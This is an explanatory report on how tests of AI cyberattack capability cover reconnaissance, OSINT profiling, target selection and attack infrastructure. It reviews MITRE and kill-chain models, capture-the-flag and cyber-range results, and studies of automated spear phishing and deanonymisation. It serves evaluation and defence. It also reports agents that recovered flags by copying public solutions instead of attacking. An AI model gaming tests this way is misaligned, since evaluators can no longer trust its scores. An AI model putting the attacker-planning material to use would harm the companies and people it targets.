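# Assessing AI in the phases before a cyber intrusion: reconnaissance, target selection and attack infrastructure

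## What attackers do before they break in

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system. The entry comes fairly late in the attacker's work. Beforehand, attackers gather information about possible victims, find out which of a victim's machines they can reach from the internet, decide whom to attack, and set up the domains, servers and accounts they will use. Security specialists call the first access the compromise, so these earlier stages are the pre-compromise phases.

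AI companies and government institutes now test what AI models can do in a cyberattack. Usually the tester gives the model a target and asks it to break in, which leaves out most of the preparation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, lists reconnaissance among the under-researched phases of an attack. Identifying what the tests omit requires two models of an intrusion that testers borrow from network defenders.

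### The kill chain

The simpler model comes from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted a piece of US military doctrine in which a force must find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an enemy, and in which a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Their "intrusion kill chain" has seven phases:

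1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches, identifies and selects targets, for example by combing conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) with a remote-control program, often inside an ordinary file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the victim, typically by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
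4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the remote-control program takes up residence there, which gives the attacker lasting access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server on the internet, and through that server the attacker gives it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, most often copying data out.

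Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders. Companies at the time tended to start responding only after an exploit had run, and the model was meant to help them catch intrusions earlier. It covers an attacker's preparations in less detail. Choosing victims is not a separate phase and appears only as "selection of targets" in the definition of reconnaissance. None of the seven phases includes acquiring infrastructure. The sixth, "command and control", is the communication between the attacker's server and a machine the attacker has already broken into. Its name might suggest that it also includes setting up the server, but somebody had to rent the server and register its domain weeks or months earlier.

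The omission matters in practice because people who study AI misuse sort their cases by these phases. When Rodriguez and colleagues grouped real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they put generating fake company profiles under weaponisation, alongside adding encryption to malware. A fake company profile is more like a rented server than a weapon, but the kill chain has no phase that fits it better.

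### The MITRE matrix

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, much more detailed than the kill chain. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, or immediate goal of the attacker, and the cells in that column are techniques, or ways to reach the goal. The edition for company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

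The catalogue first covered what attackers do after they break in. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) recounts that MITRE's researchers drew up the list in 2013, while running exercises on part of their own corporate network that assumed an attacker was already inside. They published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE built a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, for behaviour before the break-in. According to *MITRE ATT&CK*, by the security company CyCognito, PRE-ATT&CK dates from 2017 and had 15 tactics and 148 techniques. MITRE retired it on 27 October 2020 and moved its content into two new tactics of the main matrix, as MITRE's *Archived Changelog* shows.

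Reconnaissance covers gathering information that an attacker can use to plan an operation, and Resource Development covers creating, buying or stealing the means to carry it out. In August 2026, the *PRE Matrix*, the part of MITRE's catalogue for activity outside the victim's environment, listed 12 techniques for Reconnaissance and 9 for Resource Development.

The catalogue lost some detail when it went from fifteen tactics to two. PRE-ATT&CK had a tactic called Target Selection, which Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK* describes as narrowing down from strategic goals to a specific target. Neither of the present tactics has an entry for it, although most of their techniques describe something that attackers gather or acquire to use "during targeting". A tester who wrote one test for each heading in either model would therefore have no test of how well an AI system chooses victims.

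Defenders see little of this, mainly because it happens on other people's computers. An attacker who reads a firm's job advertisements, looks up its domain in a public register or rents a server from a hosting company sends nothing to the firm's own network. MITRE's *Pre-compromise* (2020), the catalogue's entry on countermeasures, notes for nearly every technique under both tactics that preventive controls do not easily stop it, because the behaviour falls outside the scope of a company's defences. MITRE's main advice on reconnaissance is to publish less. For rented botnets (networks of hijacked machines), MITRE notes that much of the activity is invisible to the target organisation and suggests looking for traces at later stages.

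There are exceptions. A scan of a firm's servers may show up in the firm's logs. Companies can register domains that resemble their own before an impostor does. Defenders may also find a command server before anyone uses it. MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) recommends internet-wide scans for the distinctive traces of the software that such servers run. But investigators mostly learn about the early phases by working backwards from a later one. Hutchins and colleagues made this a principle of analysis. If a defender detects an intrusion at the sixth phase, the earlier five must already have succeeded, and the analyst's job is to reconstruct them from whatever evidence remains.

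### Four activities and what passes between them

Dividing the preparatory work into four activities suits measurement better than either model's division, because each activity has its own product that a tester can inspect and score.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is information about people or organisations that an attacker collects from publicly available sources. MITRE's entries under Reconnaissance include employees' names and roles, email addresses, office locations, working hours, suppliers, and the outside contractors who have access to a firm's network. The resulting profile helps the attacker judge how valuable a victim is, decide whom to approach there, and write a believable fraudulent email.

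An organisation's attack surface is the set of systems and services that an outsider can reach, such as its website, its mail server and the login page that staff use from home. In attack surface mapping, the attacker finds out which internet addresses and domains belong to the organisation, and which software and versions run on them. Some of this information comes from public databases and some from active scanning, in which the attacker sends traffic to the victim's machines and studies the replies. The attacker ends up with an inventory, in which the useful entries are those that match a known weakness.

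These two activities make up reconnaissance. MITRE's tactic of that name is slightly broader because it also includes buying data from private sellers and sending messages to trick people into revealing information.

Target selection means using the profiles and inventories to decide which people or organisations to attack, and in what order. Attack infrastructure is the set of domains, servers, hosting and accounts from which the attack runs. It provides what the later phases of the kill chain need, such as an email account and a domain for delivery, and a command server for command and control. MITRE's Resource Development is again broader, and also includes malware, exploits, stolen access to networks and, since a recent addition, access to AI tools.

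| Activity | What it produces | Place in the kill chain | Place in the MITRE matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence | Profiles of people and organisations | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Attack surface mapping | An inventory of reachable systems | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Target selection | A ranked list of victims | Part of the definition of reconnaissance | No entry |
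| Attack infrastructure | Working domains, servers and accounts | None | Part of Resource Development |

These steps don't always happen in the order a table lists them. An attacker may choose a victim first, perhaps for political reasons, and then begin research. Information from one search often prompts another. Attackers can also set up infrastructure first. MITRE records that a hacking group it tracks as Ke3chang carried out reconnaissance through a network of relay machines, which the group must have had access to before it began.

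### Looking from outside and looking from inside

Attackers also gather information after they break in. They list the accounts on the machine they have reached, look for shared folders and identify other computers on the internal network. MITRE classifies this as a different tactic, Discovery.

Reconnaissance and Discovery are easy to confuse because their tools overlap. Under Reconnaissance, MITRE lists scans for vulnerable software and scans that try long lists of likely file and folder names. Network Service Discovery, a technique listed under Discovery, uses the same kinds of scan. But Reconnaissance happens outside the victim's network, where the attacker must first work out which of the internet's addresses belong to the victim. Some will be registered to cloud companies or a forgotten subsidiary, and a wrong guess means probing a stranger's machine. During Discovery the attacker is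 already inside, where nearly everything within reach belongs to the victim, and needs to find out which parts are useful.

This difference is important when testing AI. Suppose a model starts with a foothold in a closed network of a dozen machines, scans them all and finds the one with a weakness. The tester may well record a success at reconnaissance, but in MITRE's terms the model has performed discovery. It did not have to find the organisation, work out which machines the organisation owned or discard out-of-date information. Rodriguez and colleagues reported a single success rate for "information gathering and reconnaissance" that pooled OSINT, artefact prioritisation and network reconnaissance. They also listed the discovery of network credentials as a reconnaissance technique, though it looks more like work done from inside. A reader cannot tell from such a pooled score how well a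 model would do from outside.

### How testers measure AI in cyberattacks

Most of the evidence about AI and cyberattacks comes from four kinds of test, which differ in how much of an attack they reproduce.

Some evaluations use knowledge questions, often multiple-choice, about attack methods or security concepts. These are easy to run and score, but a model may have memorised the answers from its training data, and correct answers about a technique don't show that the model can carry it out.

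In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a hidden string, the "flag", by breaking into a system the tester has prepared. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to check whether the model produced the flag. In the 50 tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues used, the instructions gave the attacker's goal and details of the environment, and the model had to succeed within 30 commands.

A cyber range is a closed network of simulated machines, sometimes with simulated users and defences. It can test whether a model links many steps, from a first foothold to a distant objective.

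In an uplift study, researchers give an AI system to one group of participants and compare that group's results with those of a group working without it. The uplift is the difference in quality, speed or cost. Such a study can cover any phase of an attack, as long as the researchers can find a realistic and lawful task.

Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges must be closed off from the open internet so that the model can't harm outsiders, but attackers do their pre-compromise work on the open internet. Testers can recreate some of that environment inside the closed network with invented websites, staff profiles and company records.

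### Ten thousand firms

An invented case makes the four activities easier to compare. A criminal group extorts companies by breaking in, locking their files and demanding payment. It is considering 10,000 small firms in one country. Each attack costs money for tools, servers and the people who do the break-in and handle the negotiation. The group can afford 200 attacks, so it will attack one firm in fifty.

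A ransomware group choosing a target sees many firms that look alike, but some could pay a large ransom and others are nearly bankrupt. Some run software with a well-known flaw, and a few have good backups and would refuse to pay. The group can't observe any of this directly, so it has to infer it from what the firms reveal in public.

The group would use OSINT to learn each firm's size, its line of business and who handles its accounts. At one hour per firm, a human researcher would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, so a group without automation would research only a fraction of the firms or glance quickly at each. Attack surface mapping would show which firms expose a weak system to the internet, provided that the group matches systems to owners correctly. In target selection, the group would use these findings to choose 200 firms. Since 200 firms drawn at random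 would be about as rich and as vulnerable on average as the full 10,000, the research helps only to the extent that the chosen firms are better targets than a random draw.

The group then needs domains, servers and accounts for 200 attacks. Running everything from one server is cheap, but once one victim publishes the server's address, the remaining firms can block it. Using a separate server for each attack would avoid this, but the money would come from the same budget, so the group could attack fewer firms.

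## How far current AI tests cover these phases

AI developers use tests to decide how tightly to guard a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an association of large AI companies, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each framework sets a level of hacking ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, and the company judges from evidence whether the model has reached it. If the tests leave out most pre-compromise work, a model could become much better at that work without its scores changing.

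### DeepMind's fifty challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their March 2025 framework to cover the whole attack. They drew up seven typical attack patterns, such as phishing and denial of service, from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. In each pattern they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker. Several of these come before the break-in, including gathering information about the victim in phishing and, in attacks that use a previously unknown software flaw, choosing the targets where it would do the most damage. Reconnaissance was also one of the most common bottlenecks in their survey of Google's security experts.

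The tests they then ran match this analysis only loosely. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges of three types, taken from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs so that the answers would not be in a model's training data. In exploitation challenges, the model had to find and use a flaw in a single service or machine. In evasion challenges, it had to work without alerting security software. In network attack simulations, it had to achieve a broader goal across a simulated network, which could involve reconnaissance among other skills. Because the instructions described the environment, the model never had to find or choose its target. The pooled reconnaissance score includes OSINT, but the techniques the paper lists under reconnaissance are nearly all technical, such as scanning and collecting information about machines, and none concerns people.

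The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its results are now of historical interest. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. By skill, it solved 40% of challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities.

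The figure of 11.11% may rest on a single success. Rodriguez and colleagues do not say how many challenges tested each skill. If each challenge counted towards only one skill, just one set of numbers fits the four percentages and the total: 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. With one success in nine tries, a 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 48%, so the model's true success rate at reconnaissance could have been as high as its score on operational security. Some challenges may have counted towards two skills, in which case the figure could still rest on only 2 successes in 18 tries.

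The paper is also inconsistent about which phases researchers neglect. Its introduction lists reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in) as under-researched phases where AI shows significant potential. Its conclusion lists evasion, detection avoidance, obfuscation and persistence, and mentions reconnaissance separately as something worth assessing. The test results fit the conclusion better, because the model did relatively well at avoiding detection and poorly at gathering information. The case for AI's potential in reconnaissance therefore has to come from the records of misuse and the bottleneck analysis.

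### Knowledge questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Of its 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 20 concern reconnaissance and more than 1,200 concern finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Li and colleagues focused on exploitation because they consider it often the hardest part of an attack, and because people with much less skill can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it. The benchmark has no category for choosing victims or for attack infrastructure. A model could get every reconnaissance question wrong and lose only one percentage point on the cybersecurity section. The reconnaissance questions cover concepts and techniques, so the model never has to find a victim or choose one from a group.

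MITRE's researchers spread their questions more evenly. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing AI in offensive cyber operations, along with three trial benchmarks. One is a multiple-choice test that follows an attacker through an invented operation. *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a set of slides by Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024), shows that this test touches all 14 tactics then in the MITRE matrix, including Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Models did well on gathering information about a victim's network, one of the reconnaissance techniques. But the test has only 30 questions for more than 40 techniques, according to Cyber Security News, so a good result on any one technique is weak evidence of skill at it.

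By early 2025 DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, could answer over 90% of the questions in these tests. But it did not search for anything or choose the victim, which was given in the scenario.

### Simulated networks

OCCULT's other two benchmarks take place inside a network. In one, the model receives an artificial copy of a company's directory of accounts and permissions and has to extract information an attacker would want, such as which groups the most valuable accounts belong to. In the other, the model acts as an attacker in CyberLayer, MITRE's computer network simulator. In one of the 2024 scenarios, it had to get from one particular machine to another. The slides list "targeting" among the abilities that MITRE's tests cover, but here it means picking accounts and machines in a network the tester has supplied, rather than choosing which organisation to attack.

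*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, comes closer to pre-compromise work. Irregular studies real incidents, identifies the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated organisations in which a model faces similar decisions. The organisations have websites, login pages and internal wikis, with leaked information that a model can find only by searching systematically. Some scenarios include recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. Simulated employees, some more careful than others, respond when the model tries to deceive them.

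To do well in such a scenario, a model has to gather scattered facts about a victim and use them, as an attacker does with OSINT. It does not have to find the victim, because Irregular supplies the environment. Irregular describes no scenario in which the model chooses a target from many organisations or sets up its own servers. An attacker would also normally see some of the material, such as the internal wikis, only after breaking in. The scenarios are private, so outsiders cannot check how much of the searching happens before the first access.

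The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

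AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. In these ranges, the model had to find the database, but AISI had already chosen the company to attack and given the model access to its network.

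Anthropic and Amazon have run similar tests, and neither company asked its model to find or choose a target. Anthropic gave Claude models a toolkit called Incalmo for attacking simulated networks, with prompts that introduced the toolkit, the scenario and the goal. Amazon tested its model Nova Premier on 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Each came with the program, network traffic recording or web address that the model was to attack, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

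### Why the tests leave this work out

Much of the gap in coverage comes from how testers score models and keep them under control. A capture-the-flag task works because the tester already knows the answer, a hidden string, and in principle the model can only get it by breaking in. Testers can similarly hide a fact about an invented employee for a model to find. But they have nothing to compare a full profile of a real company with, because nobody has a complete list of what an attacker could learn about it. Target selection and setting up infrastructure don't end with finding a hidden string, so they can't be scored this way either.

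Even in tests of break-ins, a recovered flag does not always mean that the model solved the challenge. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at capture-the-flag challenges. The models recovered 1,056 flags. In 73% of these cases the log showed an actual attack, and in another 11% human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the answer by reasoning. The remaining 16% had neither form of support, usually because the flag was exposed. A test of reconnaissance would be more vulnerable to this problem. For example, many firms build email addresses from employees' names, so a model could guess a manager's address correctly without doing any research.

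Most tests exclude the public web, and OSINT is hard to test without it. According to *SecRespond* (2026), two well-known benchmarks, Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, run the model inside containers, which are sealed-off software environments. This prevents harm to outsiders, avoids legal trouble and stops the model from raising its score by looking up solutions. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the system it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from a solution published in the challenge organisers' public code repository. They also cite an earlier study in which an agent's score rose from about 13% to 24% when it could search the web, with several of its flags coming from public solutions. A tester measuring exploitation has to prevent such searches, but a test of OSINT would reward the model for finding a useful document that someone left in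 public.

Testers also fix the target in advance, so a model in a capture-the-flag task or a cyber range has nothing to select. The ransomware group in the example, by contrast, has to pick 200 firms from 10,000. To score selection, a tester needs many candidates that differ in how much they are worth to the attacker and how hard they are to break into, and must know which are good choices. Building even a few dozen organisations in as much detail as The Last Ones would be expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring whether a model can repeat a task across many targets, but their published results are success rates on separate challenges.

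It's also hard to say how good the information has to be. A break-in either works or fails, whereas a profile of a company can be partly right. One model might produce ten correct facts about a firm, while another produces forty, of which thirty are correct. An attacker who sends thousands of emails would prefer the second profile, since a wrong address does almost no harm. The first is better for a single phone call to the head of accounts, where one mistake could give the caller away. The tester therefore has to decide what the information is for before setting a pass mark.

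MITRE's directory test avoids this difficulty by giving a graded score. Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same queries through BloodHound, an established tool for analysing such directories, treated its output as the correct answer, and counted how many of those entries the model also found. This worked because the artificial directory was complete and BloodHound could read all of it. No tool reads everything the public web contains about a company.

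Testers of ordinary security products have neglected this phase too, so the gap did not begin with AI. MITRE, which tests commercial products against imitations of real attackers, first included the Reconnaissance tactic in a round that imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda.

### Do cyber ranges already test reconnaissance?

A critic might argue that there is no such gap, because cyber ranges already include reconnaissance and strong models complete it easily. AISI's report on Mythos Preview describes the range The Last Ones as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. Initial reconnaissance is the first of nine milestones on an AISI chart reproduced by the news site The Decoder. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps in AISI's first tests, and a model that finishes the range must have completed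 all of its reconnaissance.

There is more evidence on reconnaissance. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research, cites 17 works on it and treats it as the usual opening phase of an automated attack. Milner and colleagues labelled each step in their test logs by phase and found that 52% of the models' steps were reconnaissance and 15% were exploitation.

But the work these sources call reconnaissance mostly begins with a target already chosen. In its later report on the same ranges, AISI says that they simulate attacks on networks "where initial access has already been gained". The first milestone of The Last Ones is therefore closer to what MITRE calls Discovery. In the logs that Milner and colleagues studied, the most common reconnaissance activity was probing the live service that the challenge provided. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025),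 a study of AI in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), lists five typical reconnaissance techniques, all of which examine machines or web pages in the target environment. The survey does mention an agent that does reconnaissance from outside, by searching for systems exposed to the internet.

A model that can interpret a scan of an internal network can probably interpret a scan of a public server, and it would recognise outdated software in either place. The tests would still not cover matching servers to their owners or discarding old information. AISI also points out that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so they do not test whether a model can explore without being detected.

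CyScenarioBench is better evidence for the critic, because the models Irregular tests have to find leaked information on a simulated organisation's websites. Testers can evidently build such material, and some already use it. But even CyScenarioBench does not test attack infrastructure or the choice between target organisations.

Models may still be good at pre-compromise work. OSINT consists largely of searching for text, reading it and comparing sources, which language models do well in other settings. A model that struggles in a cyber range might compile excellent profiles of a company's staff, but the published range scores would not show this.

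### Capability and risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to inferring risk from such scores. They argue that a risk assessment has to establish what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how much harm it would do. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and provides partial evidence of how often it would happen, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. Attackers also consider how much expertise the model requires and whether it saves money, lets them attack more people at once or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts the model and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or enables people who could not have attacked before.

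Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write convincing fraudulent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counts attacks independently, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not what held attackers back.

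If Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right, cheap domains mattered more to phishing than good prose did. Domains are part of attack infrastructure, which hardly any AI test covers. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one drop in one series of figures. Both researchers say that the cause is unclear and that criminals' slow adoption of the new tools could explain the pattern.

Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose. Sceptical people ignore them, so the scammer spends time only on those gullible enough to reply. If he is right, a test of how fluently a model writes would not measure whether it can help such a scammer select victims with little effort.

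Lukošiūtė and Swanda then built their own benchmark of 100 questions like those an attacker might ask a chat assistant. Three of the questions touch on Reconnaissance and none on Resource Development, while 23 concern evading defences. These questions did not need a flag, a closed network or a fixed target, and neither did the WMDP questions, of which 1% concern reconnaissance. The gap therefore can't be due only to practical obstacles to testing, and is also a result of testers choosing to ask about other things.

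## Gathering open-source intelligence on people and organisations

In a test of open-source intelligence (OSINT) gathering, the tester gives a model the name of a person or organisation, and the model searches public sources and returns a profile. Each claim in the profile is right, wrong, or true of a different person or organisation. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have run similar tests, mostly to find out whether language models can automate spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails written for one recipient. Most groups counted how many people clicked on the emails, and few checked the profiles claim by claim.

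### Marking a profile

To grade a profile, the tester needs to know the truth about its subject. Suppose Anna Berg, an invented person, is head of accounts at a small furniture importer, and the tester has listed twelve facts about her that a patient searcher could find from public sources. A model returns ten claims about her.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Works at the furniture importer | Right |
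| Is head of accounts | Right |
| Work email address | Right |
| Name of her manager | Right |
| Attended a trade fair in March | Right |
| Her firm uses a certain payroll provider | Right |
| Her office is on Mill Street | Out of date: the firm moved last year |
| Ran a half-marathon in May | True of another Anna Berg |
| Studied law | True of another Anna Berg |
| Speaks Portuguese | Invented: no source mentions it |

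Precision is the share of the model's claims that are right, here 6 out of 10 (60%). Recall is the share of the listed facts that the model found, here 6 out of 12 (50%). The rate of mistaken identity is 20%, and the rate of invention is 10%. The tester would also record how long the profile took and how much it cost.

A model can raise its precision by leaving out uncertain claims. Without the last four claims, its precision would have been 100% and its recall still 50%. Averages can also hide how errors are spread across profiles. Among 100 profiles of ten claims each, 40 wrong claims might mean one error in each of 40 profiles, or four profiles that are entirely about the wrong person. Precision is 96% either way, but the attacker has 60 error-free profiles in the first case and 96 in the second.

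Testers can get a list of true facts by inventing people or by using real people whose details they already know. Using real people raises questions of consent and data protection.

### Contact details

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) came close to marking individual claims. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build agents, meaning language models that can use tools. For each of ten leading universities, an agent received the university's name and had to list its computer science professors, then find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. The best GPT-4o agent, which could both search the web and open pages, found 570 professors. It found the right email address for 95.9% of them, the office for 91.2%, the web page for 77.7% and the phone number for 71.4%. The Claude version found 612 professors and was better at web pages (92.0%)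 but worse at phone numbers (62.4%). Google's Gemini refused the task.

The 95.9% figure overstates how reliable a single answer is. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a detail as correct if any of the five answers matched what was online. If the five tries were independent, an agent that got an address right only 47% of the time would reach the same score. A model's repeated answers tend to agree, so the real rate is probably well above 47%, but an attacker with five answers would still have to work out which to use.

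The researchers had no complete list of professors, so they could not measure recall for professors' names. They could measure it for students' names, because professors list their research group members on their own web pages. The GPT-4o agent scored 99% on both precision and recall for students' names. This task was easier than it sounds, because the agent already had the address of the professor's page and mostly had to follow links and copy a list.

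Invented names were a serious problem for models without web access. Working from memory, Claude gave 1,384 names, of which 795 belonged to real computer science professors, a precision of 57%. It still produced more correct names than the agent with web access. GPT-4o, also without web access, scored below 1% on both measures for students' names.

Kim and colleagues found that a simpler agent, which read only search results, took 9.1 seconds on average to collect one person's details, at an average cost of 2.2 cents. The high-scoring agent also opened pages, which takes longer, so these figures don't measure the time and cost of producing an accurate profile.

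### Whole profiles

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues asked for more than contact details. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but the researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. A university ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand, and the researchers fully explained the study to participants afterwards.

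An agent based on GPT-4o searched for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile of their interests, work and colleagues. The researchers graded 88% of the profiles as correct and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person.

These are good results for 2024, though the task was fairly easy. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. Only about half of the participants were in groups that received AI-written emails, so the 4% is one or two people. The grades also do not measure precision or recall, because nobody compared the profiles with a list of facts. A profile with nine correct claims and one invented claim could have received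 the top grade.

The researchers also wrote four profiles by hand, which took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds each, aiming for as much information as the agent usually found. The agent needed no human time, and the whole process, including the email, cost about four cents per person. A later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same results from the same 101 participants, so it does not count as a second experiment.

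### Naming the authors of anonymous accounts

Mistaken identity matters most when the searcher starts without a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out who is behind an online account. An attacker who could do this might connect an employee to opinions, hobbies or complaints they posted under a pseudonym.

To avoid exposing people who were trying to hide, they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each search cost between $1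 and $4, far more than finding a professor's phone number in the earlier experiment but little compared with paying an investigator for hours of work.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of these 33, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, though they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain.

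The Hacker News result probably overstates how many people an attacker could identify. Somebody who links an account to LinkedIn is not hiding, and their posts still reflect some of that openness. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary accounts. Even if they are right, precision would fall. Suppose the agent still named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users but correctly identified only 34, because the others wrote more carefully. Then 42% of the names it gave would be wrong. Before trusting a name, an attacker would need to know roughly how many targets are identifiable at all.

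A second experiment used a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles. A model extracted clues from the posts, a search produced a shortlist, a model compared the shortlisted candidates, and the system answered only if its confidence passed a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the system identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Without the comparison step, recall was 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from telling similar people apart. The method did much worse at connecting accounts across Reddit's film forums, with a recall of 2.8% at the same precision.

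### What researchers have measured so far

Direct measurements like these are unusual. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 studies, 14 of them on subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, and examined 48 others in detail. More than twenty studies raise the concern that AI invents information, but only one measured how often a complete OSINT system does so. That system, which combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a purpose-built document collection, had an invention rate of 4% and failed to finish 11% of its tasks. Its data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test. Kim and colleagues partly measured the same problem by counting wrongly named professors, and their figure for a model without web access was far worse than 4%.

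The survey also contains evidence that chatbots are weak at extracting names and other specifics from text, which is a large part of building a profile. Palmieri and colleagues report an evaluation of seven chatbots on Twitter posts about cybersecurity. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at deciding which posts were relevant. But all seven chatbots scored about 25% below smaller models trained for the job at picking out particular items, such as the names of malware or attackers.

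This is weak evidence about profiling today, because the chatbots are several generations old and an oddly named malware strain is harder to recognise than an employer or an email address. Kim and colleagues' agents had little trouble with contact details once they could open the pages. Still, the result is a reason to score the specific facts in a profile separately, since a well-written summary can contain the wrong surname.

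Palmieri and colleagues report that OSINT has no shared benchmark, so researchers cannot compare one system's results with another's. They also found that researchers had tested OSINT agents only on genuine material. But a company might leave old staff pages online or plant false ones. Kim and colleagues also suggest that websites could show scrambled contact details to automated visitors. A model's precision against such a company could be much lower than in any published test.

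The experiments largely leave out companies themselves. Kim and colleagues began with an institution and obtained a staff list, but none of the studies described here scored a profile of a firm, which would cover things like its suppliers, its outside contractors and who approves its payments. The subjects were mostly academics, whose employers publish a great deal about them. Less information is usually public about the staff of a company such as a furniture importer.

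### Clicks as a measure of profiling

Click rates measure the result attackers want, but they depend on more than the profile of the recipient. They also depend on how well the email reads, whom it appears to come from and how busy the recipient is. Good or bad writing can therefore outweigh the quality of the profile.

Heiding and colleagues' experiment has this problem. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that the AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person could correct the system's work. Many readers would conclude that the AI system matched experts at researching people.

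The experts wrote one invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to their whole group, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers. An email with almost no OSINT behind it therefore did as well as emails based on individual profiles. The profiles may have added nothing, or they may have made up for weaker writing. The groups were also small, and a rate of 54% among 25 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. In comments left afterwards, about 40% of participants in the AI groups gave personal relevance as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group, so the profiles may have helped a little.

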